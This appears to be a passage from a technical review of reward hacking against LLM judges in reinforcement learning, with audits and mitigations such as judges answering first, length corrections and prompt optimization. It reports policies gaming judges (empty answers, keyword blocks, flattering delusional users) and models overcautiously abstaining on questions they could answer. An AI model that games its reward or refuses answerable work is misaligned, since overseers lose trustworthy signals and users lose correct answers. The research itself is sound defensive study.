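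Judges can also wrongly reject the same answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The models never learned to abstain with a lenient judge, so the researchers made it stricter until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions it had not trained on, the Llama model then declined to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. A majority vote of five equally strict judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models lost 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

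### Having the judge answer first

Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before comparing was much more effective than adding judges. With this change, a Qwen3-4B judge accepted 1.2% of the trained policy's wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's solution throughout. It had accepted 72% when told to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain.

If the judge's answer is independent, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, however persuasive the policy becomes. Zhou also used a version of this judge as the reward, which solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the change prevented exploitation without making the policy better at mathematics.

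Having the judge answer the task first requires a judge that can solve it. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the share that passed the tests. Answering first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The method also requires final answers that a program can compare, which excludes essays and most conversation.

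Yue and Vance removed the judge. They sampled 32 answers per question before training and rewarded the model for giving the majority answer if at least 20 samples agreed, or for abstaining if fewer did. On a 100-point scale, this came within 0.2 points of training with the correct answers on average, and the models kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. It did 3.4 points worse where the untrained model was often confidently wrong.

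### Training a judge on outputs that fool it

Developers can search for outputs that a judge overrates and teach a model to recognise them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a "hacker" policy to find exploits in a frozen reward model, and an "auditor" to detect them from the reward model's internal activations. In ordinary training, the auditor then reduces the reward for any output it flags. It may miss other kinds of exploits because it learns only from those the hacker found.

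Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of blocking a single flaw in four runs. They blocked it by rule, which catches the flaw better than any trained detector could. In two runs they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had in the original runs. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and it began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. A developer should therefore expect to repeat the search for flaws several times, starting with those that have the highest exposure.

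### Correcting for length and style

Features such as length matter because a policy can apply them to any prompt. In Yue and Vance's experiments, only about 9% of the effect of rewarding particular wrong answers carried over to new questions, but when a judge rewarded long answers, the policy also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an earlier finding that rewarding a policy for length alone worked about as well as using a learned reward model.

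The simplest correction subtracts a length bonus from the judge's score. If the judge adds 0.5 to the longer reply's score, subtracting 0.5 restores the true gap. But the bonus is hard to estimate. Suppose longer replies are in fact better by 0.2 on average. A regression of the judge's scores on length would then give an effect of 0.7, and subtracting all of it would penalise length that improves the reply. Pairs that differ only in padding give a more accurate estimate. With newer judges that score padded replies lower, the correction may have to raise those scores instead.

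Longer answers can also be better. A model trained with one of Yue and Vance's judges learned to reply in full sentences. Its replies doubled in length, and it fixed a third of its earlier errors. A length correction strong enough to keep the answers short might have removed this gain.

Another approach is to remove the style before judging. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had a model build chains of words and criticise its own links, and this commentary could affect the judge's verdict on the links. For their stricter measure of quality, they deleted the commentary first. This works when the content can be separated from the presentation, but not when the judge should also assess tone.

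The case for these corrections is based here on how readily policies learn the biases, not on results from policies trained with a corrected judge. A direct test would be to train two policies against the same judge, applying the correction for only one of them, and have people compare their replies.

### Giving uncertain verdicts less weight

A soft label already gives an uncertain judgment less influence. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to tasks with many steps. The judge compares consecutive states several times, and the researchers train a model on these comparisons to score each state. The reward for a step is the new state's score minus the previous one's. If the judge picks each state equally often, the two scores become equal and the reward is zero.

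In a grid world with two locked doors, researchers gave this method labels that were only 60% accurate. With ten labels per comparison, the agent performed nearly optimally. The majority of ten such labels is right about 73% of the time if ties count as half, and the scoring model averages out more noise across comparisons. Averaging works here because the researchers added the errors at random. It would not correct a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer replies.

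A reward model may rate two replies as equal because they are equally good or because they are unlike anything in its training data. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, distinguish these cases by measuring how far a pair lies from that data. They send unfamiliar pairs to a stronger but slower reasoning judge and let the reward model decide the rest. With the same number of calls to the reasoning judge, this produced more accurate preferences and better policies than sending it random pairs.

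Some measures of uncertainty are less useful than others. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier study in which using an ensemble of reward models to choose pairs for labelling worked no better than choosing at random. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that general-purpose language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty.

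An evaluator may be confident about outputs that exploit it. Rentschler and Roberts used the evaluator's confidence that an answer was right as the reward, and this confidence rose while accuracy collapsed. Giving more weight to confident verdicts would have strengthened a misleading reward.

### Auditing before training

To estimate exposure, Lyu and colleagues ran each judge on their 14 kinds of empty answer to 471 problems. They also drew 4,000 samples from each starting policy on each set of problems, about 5% as many as in one training run. In their first set of runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 became widely exploited. That threshold then correctly predicted whether a policy would exploit the judge in 8 of 9 runs with new judges.

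The audit is also worth running on recent judges. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 85% of the problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of them.

The models lost the capitals because the judge rejected correct answers, which an audit of false positives would have missed. Yue and Vance recommend having the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, then counting rejections by type of question. Models lost no more than 12% of the category when the judge rejected at most two of the twelve former-state capitals, but between 28% and 98% when it rejected seven or more.

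Both audits look for errors that someone has thought to test for. Optimizing a prompt against the judge can reveal others. In Biddulph and Carroll's method, one model attempts the tasks under a system prompt, and a second reads the outputs and rewards and rewrites the prompt, keeping revisions that raise the reward. The changes are in the prompt rather than the model's weights, so the developer can read in plain language what the judge rewards. Wahi saw this happen by accident. A judge favoured certain keywords, and a prompt optimizer exploited this by making the agent open every explanation with a block of them.

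Biddulph and Carroll tried the method in three settings with known flaws. In one, the reward favoured agreeing with delusional ideas, but only for users who trusted AI. Among models that often exploited the reward, optimized prompts described the exploit more consistently than the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning did. Deleting the instructions that described the exploit reduced exploitation and raised true quality. Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimization.

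The method can miss exploits. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, and the optimizing models tended not to suggest exploits until the researchers asked for them. Optimized prompts also don't need to mention things the model already does. In an early version of the word-chain task, for example, the model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't need to discourage self-criticism. Sampling the policy's ordinary outputs would reveal such a habit, so the two kinds of audit complement each other.

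One trial run without exploitation doesn't show that a judge can't be exploited. When Zhou repeated the self-training experiment with a Gemma model, the model exploited its own verdicts in three of five runs.

### Checking late outputs with people

During training, a developer can have people compare the current policy's outputs with those of the starting policy. Comparing two outputs from the current policy is a poor test, because both may have the same flaw.

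How often the checks are done matters more than how large they are. A flaw in 1% of outputs has a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. At the growth rate in the earlier example, it would reach 9% after 24 updates, and a sample of 50 would then have a 99% chance of containing it. The person reading the sample still has to recognise the flaw, which is easy if it is a stock reassurance but hard if it is one wrong sum in a fluent solution.

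People should also judge whether each reply is satisfactory on its own, because in Li and colleagues' experiment the share of satisfactory replies fell while the policy won more comparisons.

The developer should break the results down by type of prompt. Yue and Vance compared models trained with strict judges to models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. The two groups refused almost the same number of questions they could have answered, 25.5 and 26.6 per 100. Only a breakdown by type showed that the models trained with strict judges had stopped answering most questions about the capitals of former states.
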